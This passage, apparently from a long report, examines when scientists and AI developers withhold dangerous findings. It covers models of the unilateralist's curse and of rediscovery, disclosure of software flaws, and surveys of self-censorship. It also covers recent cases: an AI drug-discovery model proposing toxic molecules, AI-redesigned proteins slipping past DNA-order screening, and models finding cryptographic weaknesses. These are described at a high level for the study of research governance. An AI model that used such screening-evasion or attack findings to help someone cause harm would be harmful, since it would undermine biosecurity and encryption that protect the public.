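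These patterns are suggestive, but they rest on only seven cases. A condition assigned to the cases by coin toss would have a 1 in 128 chance of matching all seven outcomes, success or failure, and a 1 in 16 chance of matching at least six. Historians can easily think of 20 conditions that might explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed, and they can usually explain away one exception. If all 20 conditions were assigned by coin toss, the chance that at least one would fit with no more than one exception would still be about 72 per cent.

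The cases are not independent. Berg helped organise the 1974 pause, joined the discussions about embryos in 2015 and signed the call for a moratorium in 2019. Baltimore opened Asilomar and chaired the Washington summit. Critics of the bird flu pause complained that it was not enough like Asilomar. If later scientists copied a method because it was famous, its repeated use is not separate evidence that it works.

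People have also picked these seven cases because they became public, which happens most easily when somebody refuses, leaks a paper or starts an argument. The sample therefore probably contains too many failures. It may also contain too few bad decisions to withhold results, since a useful result that is never published is as hard to find as a dangerous one.

Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the researcher who abandoned a paper at the NSA's request in the 1980s did any good by keeping quiet. Landau doesn't give the researcher's name or the paper's subject or date. The paper might have exposed American codes, or it might have helped banks protect their customers years earlier. Another cryptographer may have published the same idea six months later. In most such cases, outsiders don't even know that someone kept quiet.

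## Mathematical models of agreements to withhold

Seven cases are too few to show whether an agreement failed because it had too many members, because they distrusted one another, or because an outsider was about to find the same thing. In a model, these causes can be separated by changing one number at a time. The three models here deal with misjudgement, distrust and independent rediscovery. Their numbers are illustrative unless a source is given.

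### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several research groups have made the same dangerous finding, and each wants only what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the finding will still be published too often. It takes only one group to publish, and that will be the group that most underestimates the danger. The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

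If each of N groups independently has a probability p of wrongly judging publication safe, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one publishes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 5 per cent for every group, the chance that at least one publishes rises from about 23 per cent for 5 groups to 64 per cent for 20 and 99 per cent for 100.

The paper suggests several remedies. One is for groups to share their evidence and reasoning, which helps if one of them has missed something. But people often still disagree after a full discussion, and when a finding is dangerous, the dispute may be over whether to share the details at all.

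A group can also discount its own judgement. In one of the paper's examples, the typical error in estimating a finding's value is 1, and the true values vary by about as much. If only one group could publish, it should do so whenever its estimate is above zero. If one other group could also publish, the estimate should be above 0.54, and if three others could, above 1.

Groups can also keep their opinions but give up acting on them alone, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Fermi did this in 1939 when he went along with the majority. Even letting the tallest person decide, a deliberately silly rule from the paper, would cut the risk with 20 groups from 64 per cent to 5 per cent. A majority vote would cut it further. With five groups, at least three would have to make the same mistake, which happens about once in 860 times. If a vote is impossible, a group can estimate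 how one would go.

Giving every member a veto over publication creates the opposite bias. If 20 members each independently object to 5 per cent of safe papers, the group will block 64 per cent of safe papers. Under such a rule, any one of the six members of the American biosecurity board who voted against Fouchier's bird flu paper would have been enough to stop it.

These figures assume independent mistakes, but scientists read the same journals and can be misled by the same evidence. Suppose that all 20 groups are misled together 4 per cent of the time, and that otherwise each errs independently about 1 per cent of the time. Each group is still wrong about 5 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one publishes drops from 64 per cent to 22. The majority vote becomes less reliable, however, because it now fails at least 4 per cent of the time.

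### Would sensible people fall for it?

The curse also depends on groups not allowing for it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a group's decision matters only if nobody else publishes. If the other groups all follow their own judgement, their silence means that they all think the paper is harmful, which should make the group doubt its own favourable opinion.

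But if every group reasons this way and stays silent, silence no longer reveals what anyone thinks, and each group has reason to trust its own judgement again. The solution is for groups that favour publication to publish only some of the time. According to the post, if there are 15 groups that are each right 75 per cent of the time and consider the two possible mistakes equally bad, a group that favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15 per cent.

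Under that rule, a harmful paper is published about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if each group follows its own judgement. But a good paper stays unpublished 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote makes either mistake less than 2 per cent of the time, so even perfectly rational groups do much better if they can talk.

Real people seem to make only part of this adjustment. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants often acted alone when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from acting. The first tendency was usually stronger, but less so when only a few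 people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

In one of the games, a group had to open one of two boxes, and any member could force it to open the second. Each member had a private clue about which box held a prize. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a simulation built for a course, fits a curve to the results. On that curve, people force the second box to be opened when their clue is about 76 per cent reliable, whether the group has 3 members or 20. The best threshold is about 75 per cent for a group of 3 and about 94 per cent for a group of 20, so people in the larger group act much too readily.

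People may behave better with practice. The LessWrong post cites a study of federal auctions in which firms coped impressively well with the winner's curse. Firms can learn from overpaying because they can bid in many auctions, but few scientists decide more than once whether to publish something catastrophic.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a historical objection to their own argument. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to the papers. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote among the public. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the same history as a reason to doubt that unilateral action needs discouraging.

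That second reply makes the result depend on who votes. Polling only those able to act also leaves out anyone who gave up the work because it seemed dangerous. For example, Kate Adamala stopped working towards a mirror cell, so she might one day have no vote on whether to build one.

Some disagreements come from different values rather than mistakes. The paper's example of the curse is *The Progressive*, a magazine whose staff worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s. They believed secrecy kept nuclear policy from proper public scrutiny. A government could have agreed with them about every fact and still kept the secret because it cared less about openness.

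### Trusting the other groups

The curse can arise without any selfishness, but scientists also want credit. Suppose a group values publishing now at 10 and a secret that everyone keeps at 15, including the value it places on preventing harm. If it withholds and is then scooped, it gets 0. If q is the probability that all the others comply, withholding is worth 15q on average, which is more than 10 only if q is above two thirds.

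If four other groups decide independently, each must be about 90 per cent likely to comply for the chance that all four do to be about two thirds (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). With 19 other groups, each must be about 98 per cent likely to comply. A group may therefore publish even though it would much prefer that everyone kept quiet, which is roughly how Joliot reasoned in 1939.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. No group gains by departing from what all the others do, whether they withhold or publish. Which outcome occurs depends largely on what each group expects the others to do.

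An agreement can be designed to require less trust. A dated deposit with a journal might save a scooped group some credit, say 6 points. A fund might give any group that withholds a payment worth 2 points, much as Szilard proposed for young physicists.

| Arrangement | Value if all comply | Value if scooped | Needed chance that all comply | Needed trust in each of four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
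| No protection | 15 | 0 | 67% | 90% |
| Deposit | 15 | 6 | 44% | 82% |
| Payment | 17 | 2 | 53% | 85% |
| Deposit and payment | 17 | 8 | 22% | 69% |

If the deposit preserved the full 10 points, a group would lose nothing by waiting and would not need to trust anyone. Deposits can also make defecting less attractive, because a group gains little by publishing first if a dated manuscript shows that someone else found the result earlier.

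It also matters whether the groups decide independently. If a single editor or funder effectively controls what all four do, only that person has to keep to the agreement, and a 67 per cent chance of that is enough. This may be a large part of why Breit's committee did better than Szilard's telegram.

No amount of trust helps if a group values joint secrecy at less than 10. A company might, for example, expect most of the harm from publication to fall on strangers. It would then do better by publishing regardless of what the others did, and only a penalty or a larger payment could lead it to withhold.

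How much one group's restraint reduces the danger from risky work depends on how its rivals respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI companies that divide their resources between research, safety and customers. When one company almost stops its research, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their resources, and the modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what a common rule would achieve, so in this model acting alone is useful, but much less so than an agreement.

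### How long a secret lasts

Even if every member complies, an agreement keeps a finding secret only until an outsider makes the same finding. Suppose k outside groups are searching, and each makes the finding at rate r a year. Together they make it at rate kr, so the secret lasts 1/(kr) years on average. If r is 0.1, roughly a 10 per cent chance per group per year, the secret lasts an average of two years with five groups and about ten weeks with 50. The actual time varies widely around the average. With five groups, the secret has a 39 per cent chance of ending within the first year.

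The best data on r come from software flaws, because different people often report the same one. The think tank RAND studied a collection of flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Others had discovered about 5.7 per cent of them after one year and 40 per cent after 14 years, according to CyberScoop. A constant rate of 5.7 per cent a year would give about 56 per cent after 14 years. The observed figure is probably lower because people find the easy flaws first.

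Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that RAND's collection was small and possibly unusual. The collection also recorded when flaws became public, so it would miss a flaw that a foreign spy agency found and kept secret.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 2,600 flaws in widely used software and found that two or more people had independently reported 12.7 per cent of them. For Google's Chrome browser and Android system, over 60 per cent of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects internet traffic, went unnoticed for years before two teams found it within days of each other.

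The near-simultaneous neutron results from Paris and New York in 1939 fit the same pattern. A new result or technique can put the next finding within several groups' reach at once, so r is probably highest just after a discovery becomes possible. Scientists deciding whether to withhold a new finding should therefore expect less time before another group makes it than they would calculate from the long-run average.

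The formula also treats all searchers as interchangeable. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave AI models source files containing flaws that other AI systems had found. Repeated attempts rediscovered most of the flaws, and dividing the attempts among several models worked better than giving them all to one, because the flaws each model missed only partly overlapped. Ten laboratories using the same method may likewise add less to k than ten using different methods.

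Secrets also leak. Suppose five outside groups are searching and 40 people know the secret, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of revealing it. The risk of leaks cuts the secret's average life from two years to about 13 months. An organiser who recruits more members to build trust may therefore shorten the secret's life.

Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before a fix was public, knowing only roughly what it concerned. Announcing that a secret exists can therefore be enough of a hint to raise r, much as Flerov guessed that there was a bomb project partly from the silence of American journals.

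Withholding a finding can be worthwhile even if somebody else will soon find the same thing, though people often argue otherwise, because a shorter secret also holds back less research. Suppose each year of secrecy prevents harm worth 8 and loses research worth 3, for a net gain of 5. Two years would gain 10 and ten weeks about 1, so both are worthwhile if secrecy takes no effort to arrange. If arranging it takes effort worth 2, however long the secret lasts, only the two-year secret is worth keeping. The expected length matters mainly because of such fixed effort, or because people need a minimum amount of time to prepare.

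### When publication also helps defenders

These models treat publication as harmful, but a dangerous finding may also show defenders what to repair. Computer-security researchers have long disagreed about how much this helps. The usual case for finding and fixing flaws is that it leaves fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found no clear evidence that it does. The data were consistent with people finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years, as would happen if fixing them hardly reduced the number left. Publishing a flaw that attackers would probably never have found might help them more than anyone else.

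Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* gave some reason for more optimism. It found that flaws in the operating system OpenBSD did become scarcer, though a subsequent analysis with more data showed that the decline came later and was slower.

The usual compromise is to tell the software's maker privately and publish after a deadline. This works if the maker can fix the flaw before somebody else finds it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software flaws, reports that in a sample of 1,417 advisories, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. In the rediscovery model with r at 0.1, a secret has at least an 85 per cent chance of lasting that long if there are five outside groups, and a 20 to 27 per cent chance if there are 50.

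Companies have begun to shorten their disclosure deadlines for this reason. Anthropic says it will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws reported from January 2027, partly because others increasingly find the same flaws (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people report perhaps a third of its valid security bugs more than once (Bagnall, 2026).

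Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, goes further and argues that confidentiality matters much less now that attackers can use an AI model to find the same flaws. When Valsorda published this argument in June, it seemed premature for the hardest flaws. A month earlier, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) had tested three widely available models on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. The models were given the right files, but the best of them found only two of the flaws. Publicly available models have improved since then.

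Bagnall also gives a reason to keep coordinating fixes even when secrets are short-lived. AI makes it easier to work out an attack from a fix or an announcement, so users of any program fixed late are exposed. Anthropic plans to wait 30 days after a fix is available before releasing full technical details.

Recent evidence suggests that disclosing many more flaws need not cause many more attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large American firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms, which could not use it. The American firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese and Russian firms. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, but the number exploited did not change.

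The unchanged number is more informative than the falling share, because a firm can lower the share by disclosing many flaws that nobody wants to exploit. The unchanged number suggests that the extra disclosures did little harm, at least at first, but it doesn't show that they prevented attacks. Removing flaws might prevent attacks later. Anthropic also chose the firms, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

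A broader count in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) suggests the same. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws from the first half of 2026, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the usual rate. But half of the first confirmed attacks came within 80 days of disclosure, compared with 120 days a year earlier.

These results apply to flaws that somebody can repair. Anthropic will negotiate a longer deadline when a fix takes more time, as it may for critical infrastructure. Szilard could not have set such a deadline, because no government could have made its cities safe from an atomic bomb. Bird flu falls in between, since health officials can watch for dangerous mutations and prepare vaccines, but this may take far longer than releasing a software fix.

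## Surveys and interviews of scientists about withholding

Surveys and interviews suggest that scientists withhold work more often than the famous cases imply. They usually do so at an earlier stage than publication, and often to avoid trouble for themselves.

### Formal rules and unspoken ones

Joanna Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz published an early interview study of self-censorship by scientists in *Science* in 2005. Kempner had interviewed 41 American academics in 2002 and 2003 about "forbidden knowledge", which she defined for them as knowledge "too taboo, sensitive or controversial to produce". *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) gives a fuller account of the interviews. Kempner approached 95 people, mostly at top-ranked universities, and 43 per cent completed an interview. The interviewees included ten sociologists, nine microbiologists and nine researchers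 who studied drugs and alcohol.

CBS News reported that half of the scientists interviewed felt constrained by formal limits, such as the restrictions on funding for stem-cell research, and that more felt constrained by unspoken rules. About 42 per cent had faced public censure over their work (Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?*). The constraint they mentioned most often was the expectation of being punished.

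One drug researcher knew that paying cocaine-dependent patients to stay clean worked very well. Nobody had told the researcher's group to avoid studying this, but they did because they thought the public would object. The researcher imagined how it would look on the front page of the local paper.

HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* points out that people can see a formal rule and campaign to change it. An unspoken rule is much harder to challenge, and it may also be out of date. A microbiologist told Kempner that nobody in their right mind would apply for a grant to study the genetics of race, but by the time the fuller account appeared, other scientists were interested in the subject. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA at least specified which experiments biologists should defer and when they would discuss the matter again.

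Of the 41 interviewees, 28 agreed that scientists should seek and report the truth regardless of its ethical or social implications, and 37 opposed letting editors reject papers because the results clashed with social norms. Yet 39 per cent said they or their colleagues had decided not to pursue or publish something because it went against accepted beliefs in their field.

The words "or their colleagues" make the 39 per cent figure hard to interpret. Suppose each interviewee knew about the decisions of ten colleagues as well as their own. If scientists made these decisions independently, only about 4.4 per cent of scientists would need to have dropped something for 39 per cent of interviewees to report a case. The interviews are much better evidence of how unspoken rules work than of how many scientists follow them.

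### What life scientists said they had changed

Most of Kempner's interviewees were worried about controversy, whereas the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) dealt with the danger that others could use well-intended research to cause harm. In 2007 the council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, emailed a questionnaire to 10,000 of the society's life scientists. About 16 per cent completed it, and another 4 per cent answered part of it.

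The questionnaire asked whether they had changed how they conducted or managed research because somebody might deliberately misuse it for bioterrorism. Of the 1,744 who answered, 260, or 15 per cent, said they had. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* lists what they did, and some people reported more than one change:

| Change | Respondents | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
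| Limited conversations about the research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Moved away from a research area altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
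| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

These numbers surprised most of the committee that analysed them. In an informal poll at a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in March 2008, 43 of 59 people guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken steps like these.

Journal screening had also suggested that withholding was rare. The American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use concerns. Authors had modified only four, and the journals had turned down two more because the authors would not provide full details of their methods. This doesn't contradict the survey, because the journals counted manuscripts, while the survey counted people, who could be describing anything in their careers. Editors also never see manuscripts that authors decide not to submit.

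Scientists who considered their current research dual-use were more than three times as likely to have changed something as the others (38 per cent against 11). More worryingly, of the 82 respondents whose work fell into seven categories that the US biosecurity board had singled out for possible special review, about two thirds had changed nothing, and 30 per cent did not consider their research dual-use at all. Some of that 30 per cent were probably right, since the categories were meant to catch harmless experiments as well as dangerous ones. But a scientist who doesn't recognise a danger won't withhold anything, as happened in 1940 when McMillan and Abelson published their step towards plutonium.

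It is also unclear how much good the reported changes did. The survey did not establish whether the 156 people who talked less about their research had any dangerous information to withhold. A few respondents made hostile comments about foreign scientists, which disturbed the committee. It thought such attitudes might explain some of the avoided collaborations, which the survey counted as precautions regardless of motive.

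### Who did not answer

The council warned against applying its results to American life scientists in general, because so few people had replied and it knew almost nothing about the rest. If nobody who ignored the question had changed anything, the share of the 10,000 people invited who had made changes would be 2.6 per cent instead of 15.

The same approach gives a rough idea of how many manuscripts scientists withheld. AAAS had about 65,000 life scientists as members. Assuming the 10,000 surveyed were typical of those members, about 155 members had held back a manuscript if no nonrespondents had done so. The figure rises to about 890 if nonrespondents resembled respondents. Both figures are far larger than the 18 papers on Tate's list from the 1940s, though nobody has checked whether the members' manuscripts were dangerous. The true number could be higher still if people who withheld papers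 were especially reluctant to answer.

The committee suspected the opposite, because scientists who worked on biodefence or on dangerous microbes had probably thought more about misuse and so were more likely to reply. A quarter of the respondents said they had worked with pathogens or toxins on the government's restricted list, whereas the committee estimated that fewer than 10 per cent of American life scientists could legally have been doing so at the time. Part of this gap has other causes, since the question also covered past work and some respondents may not have known what was on the list.

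Other people had good reasons not to answer. The survey left out a question about who was currently working with restricted agents, out of concern that those scientists would refuse to reply. Scientists who have promised to keep a result secret also can't readily describe it to a pollster. Kempner chose successful academics, so she would have missed the researchers who, as one interviewee put it, had "just left the field". She included computer science because governments care about research on encryption, but only one computer scientist took part.

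The National Academies cites an earlier survey about the rules on restricted pathogens, in which all 28 respondents, who were volunteers, said they had dropped at least one project. Among the hundreds of people in the 2007 survey who had worked with such pathogens, only 24 per cent reported any change. Some of the difference arises because the earlier survey covered reactions to a law and the later one covered fear of misuse. But people with a grievance are also more likely to respond to a survey about it, so a small group of volunteers can make a problem look universal.

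### Machine-learning researchers and prior review

In a survey published in 2021, a strong majority of machine-learning researchers thought that institutions in their field should assess the potential harms of research before publishing it. They also overwhelmingly opposed their colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military work, such as logistics software.

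These answers sound more cautious than those of the life scientists, of whom only 21 per cent wanted restrictions on publishing dual-use findings and 22 per cent favoured removing just the dangerous parts. But 57 per cent thought journals should have policies on dual-use research. The two groups may differ less than they appear to, because it is easy to support review when you expect your own papers to pass. The 2021 survey is also old for the field, and companies, rather than individual authors, now make many of the most consequential decisions.

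*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports that about 70 per cent of respondents believed that releasing rejected manuscripts with the authors' names could deter people from submitting careless AI-generated papers. The survey was about the quality of peer review, not dangerous results, but a conference that released all its rejected papers would also release any it had rejected as too dangerous to publish. Such a policy would need an exception, and somebody would have to decide when to use it.

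The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) come closer to the question of withholding. The interviewers recorded whether AI researchers expected companies to release models that could automate AI research or keep them for internal use. They anonymised the answers and let participants adjust them afterwards, which should have made it easier to speak frankly about an employer. Still, the answers are predictions about companies rather than reports of what the researchers themselves have done. A company might also keep such a model to itself to protect the public, stay ahead of competitors, or both, and an outsider's forecast cannot show which motive applies.

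### Why scientists suppress findings

Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, argue that scientists themselves do much of the censoring of science, mainly to protect their own reputations, keep colleagues out of trouble, or protect other people from harm. The paper mostly reviews other people's evidence. It cites a count of 64 cases in which academics tried to get a colleague punished for their scholarship, nearly all of which involved concerns about harm.

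That is good evidence that people give harm as a reason, but weaker evidence that it is their actual motive. Someone who wants to punish a rival or avoid an argument has an obvious incentive to cite harm to vulnerable people instead. People can also have more than one motive. Several of Kempner's interviewees avoided research that might stigmatise a group, and some of them also knew that such research could damage their careers.

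Clark and colleagues report that in a national survey of American faculty, 25 per cent said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. The survey also found that 91 per cent were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves, but that figure covers meetings, presentations and social media as well as publications, and "somewhat likely" is a low threshold. Some of the researchers also worked for organisations that campaign for free expression, which is a reason to check which figure is being quoted.

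The paper's main objection to self-censorship is strong, however. Suppose researchers run 40 equally good studies of a claim, and 16 support it while 24 count against it. If researchers withhold 16 of the 24 unfavourable studies because the results are unwelcome, the journals will contain 16 studies in favour and 8 against. Readers will think the evidence supports the claim two to one, when most of it counts against the claim. No researcher has lied, and each one who withheld a study may have had a kind reason for doing so.

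Scientists may also exaggerate the harm. Clark and colleagues cite some evidence that people overestimate how badly others will react to research and underestimate its benefits. They suggest forecasting contests in which scientists predict the effects of controversial papers and later find out how accurate they were. This would work reasonably well for papers that might change attitudes or policies, but badly for a paper that might help start a pandemic, because the data would have to come from a pandemic.

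The paper makes an exception for research that increases the risk of nuclear war, pandemics or other catastrophes, provided the harm is extreme, tangible and scientifically demonstrable. In early 1939, Szilard could not have demonstrated the harm scientifically without the measurement he wanted to keep secret.

### Counting what nobody published

Scientists often refuse to share data and materials for ordinary reasons, so even a complete list of missing results would not show how many were missing because they were dangerous. Bioethics Today's *Research Secrecy Revealed* describes a survey of 1,000 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at 50 American universities. A quarter said somebody had refused them data, materials, information or programming, and about half said withholding had hurt their own research or their laboratory's progress.

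Estimates of withholding can also be too high. After members of Congress attacked a group of NIH-funded researchers in 2003, Kempner contacted 157 of them and 112 responded. ABC News' *'Chilling Effect'* reports that 51 per cent had removed words such as "gay" or "AIDS" from the titles or summaries of their grant proposals, while nearly a quarter had toned down their studies or abandoned controversial proposals. Someone searching a grant database for those words would have concluded that a lot of research had disappeared, when much of it was only described differently.

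Clark and colleagues propose testing journals by sending them papers with identical methods but different results. If editors reject one version more often, the result is probably the reason. A similar experiment with ethics boards found that they were more likely to reject proposals to study discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women or minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample. This method can only detect suppression by reviewers and editors, so it can't detect cases like those of the 24 life scientists who never submitted their manuscripts.

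The most useful records may be the ones scientists make when they withhold something. Historians know about Tate's 18 papers because the authors had sent them to a journal. A biologist who never submits a draft creates no such record and may have forgotten about it ten years later.

### How the answers compare with the historical cases

Scientists who endorse complete openness often also report withholding information. Fermi, who objected to secrecy but went along with it, was much like Kempner's interviewees in this respect. The usual worry about surveys is the reverse, that people claim to be more responsible than they are.

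Like the biologists who fought Kennedy's bill in 1977, the life scientists tended to prefer self-regulation to government control. While 82 per cent wanted professional societies to have codes of conduct for dual-use research, only 26 per cent thought such research needed greater federal oversight. Two thirds did not know whether their own societies already had a code, so many of those who supported codes had apparently not checked for one.

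Refusing to submit a manuscript was the rarest change in the 2007 survey and limiting conversations was the most common, although historians have focused on unpublished papers. Berg's decision to drop his tumour-virus experiment in 1971 is therefore probably more typical than Szilard's withholding of a finished paper. The dispute over the finished bird flu papers also looks unusual.

The bigger difference is that scientists in the famous cases tried to agree on restraint, while most of the restraint in the surveys seems to have been private. A biologist who drops a project without telling anyone does not warn the next laboratory that has the same idea. Berg's private decision in 1971 did not stop other laboratories, which paused only after the public letter of 1974.

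## Findings made with AI and withheld by their developers, 2019 to 2026

AI developers have tended to announce that they have something dangerous and withhold the part that would let other people use it, whereas life scientists who held something back for fear of misuse mostly seem to have done so quietly. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over about nine months because it feared people would use the full version to mass-produce misleading text. More recently, developers and scientists have withheld things that AI models found or designed.

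### Toxic molecules, designed proteins and a redacted report

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to look for molecules that might treat diseases without being toxic. For a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect weapons, its researchers had a model look for toxic molecules instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues, reports that the model proposed about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules and left the list out of the paper.

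The list was probably less dangerous than the knowledge that the experiment worked, which anyone with similar software now had. The researchers admitted that they could erase the molecules but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". A predicted poison is still far from a weapon, because the prediction may be wrong and somebody would have to make the substance. The paper was mainly useful as a warning to others in the field; the researchers themselves wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us".

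The second case involved companies that make DNA to order and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues (2025) reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins in ways that some screening software missed. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. After the fix, the software caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

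The team also found a way to share the sensitive data selectively, which officials never managed for the bird flu papers. A non-profit biosecurity organisation holds the data, sorted into tiers by how dangerous they are. It decides who may see each tier, has them sign an agreement, and can release material that no longer needs protection. This was an easier case than bird flu because a fix existed and a fairly small group of companies most needed the details.

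In November 2026 Anthropic withheld evidence about how fast its AI models were improving. It had given METR, which evaluates AI models, access to internal data. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

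That may be a good reason. But a company with no interest in safety would also want to hide this evidence from its competitors, so readers can infer little about Anthropic's motives from the redactions. Readers are still better off than if Anthropic had published only its own summary, because METR saw the evidence, drew its own conclusion and could tell them that something was missing.

### The weaknesses Anthropic published

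The cryptography that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that people believe are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. Confidence in a system grows when capable people attack it for years and fail, so cryptographers normally publish the attacks they find. AI models began to find such attacks in 2026.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two results from Claude Mythos Preview. One was a better attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which prove where a message or website comes from. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model found and checked the attack in about 60 hours. The other was a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Each result cost roughly $100,000 in computing, and neither threatened any system in use.

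Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June. It consulted academics, gave advance copies to the US government and to companies, and then released both papers in full. The decision was fairly easy because nobody was relying on HAWK yet and the standards competition was meant to expose such weaknesses early.

The model took a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Withholding a result like this also means that fewer people can check it for mistakes.

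Anthropic anticipated a more difficult case, in which a model discovered a weakness that immediately affected real systems. It asked how researchers should respond, and thought that academia, government and industry would all have to help find the answer. The administration and the leading AI companies had already been discussing the subject privately since the summer, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

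In November Anthropic briefly restricted circulation of new findings about lattices, the mathematics behind several new post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company showed the findings to the US government and to outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group before publishing them on 30 November. The group found no practical way to break any standard in use.

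Even this brief secrecy caused trouble. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that *Nature* ran a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough. The review group then put up a website promising a statement, and people took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. Knodel wishes everyone had waited for the disclosure, which is reasonable advice when the wait is a few days and independent experts are about to publish their assessment, but harder to follow when nobody knows how long the wait will be.

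### What the agencies and companies disclosed in December

On 2 December the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly announced that American AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected some of the cryptography now in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

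The NSA sounded more worried in its own press release that day. It called the discoveries, along with the prospect of quantum computers, a significant threat, and told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

These two descriptions are compatible. The NSA pointed out that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year may still expose messages sent this year. Withholding the details can delay that exposure, but moving to better cryptography afterwards won't protect messages already recorded.

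The agencies did not name the companies or the affected systems. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the government's call the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto he was fairly surprised to see such a warning from the NSA.

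Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies were restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods, and had tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop both the models they sell and those they use internally from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

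The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, which outsiders could have used to estimate how long the secret might last. If one company had found a weakness only a fortnight after the other, a third laboratory might not be far behind. Knowing whether the companies had found the same weaknesses would also have helped with this estimate, but they did not say. They may have had a good reason to hide the dates, since a rival could use them to infer roughly how capable a model needs to be to find such weaknesses.

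The companies' plans for their own systems are perhaps the best public evidence of how seriously they take the findings, because rebuilding systems years ahead of schedule is more expensive than exaggerating a danger in a press release. They had expected to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. By comparison, an executive order from June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest.

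### Reports of a pause

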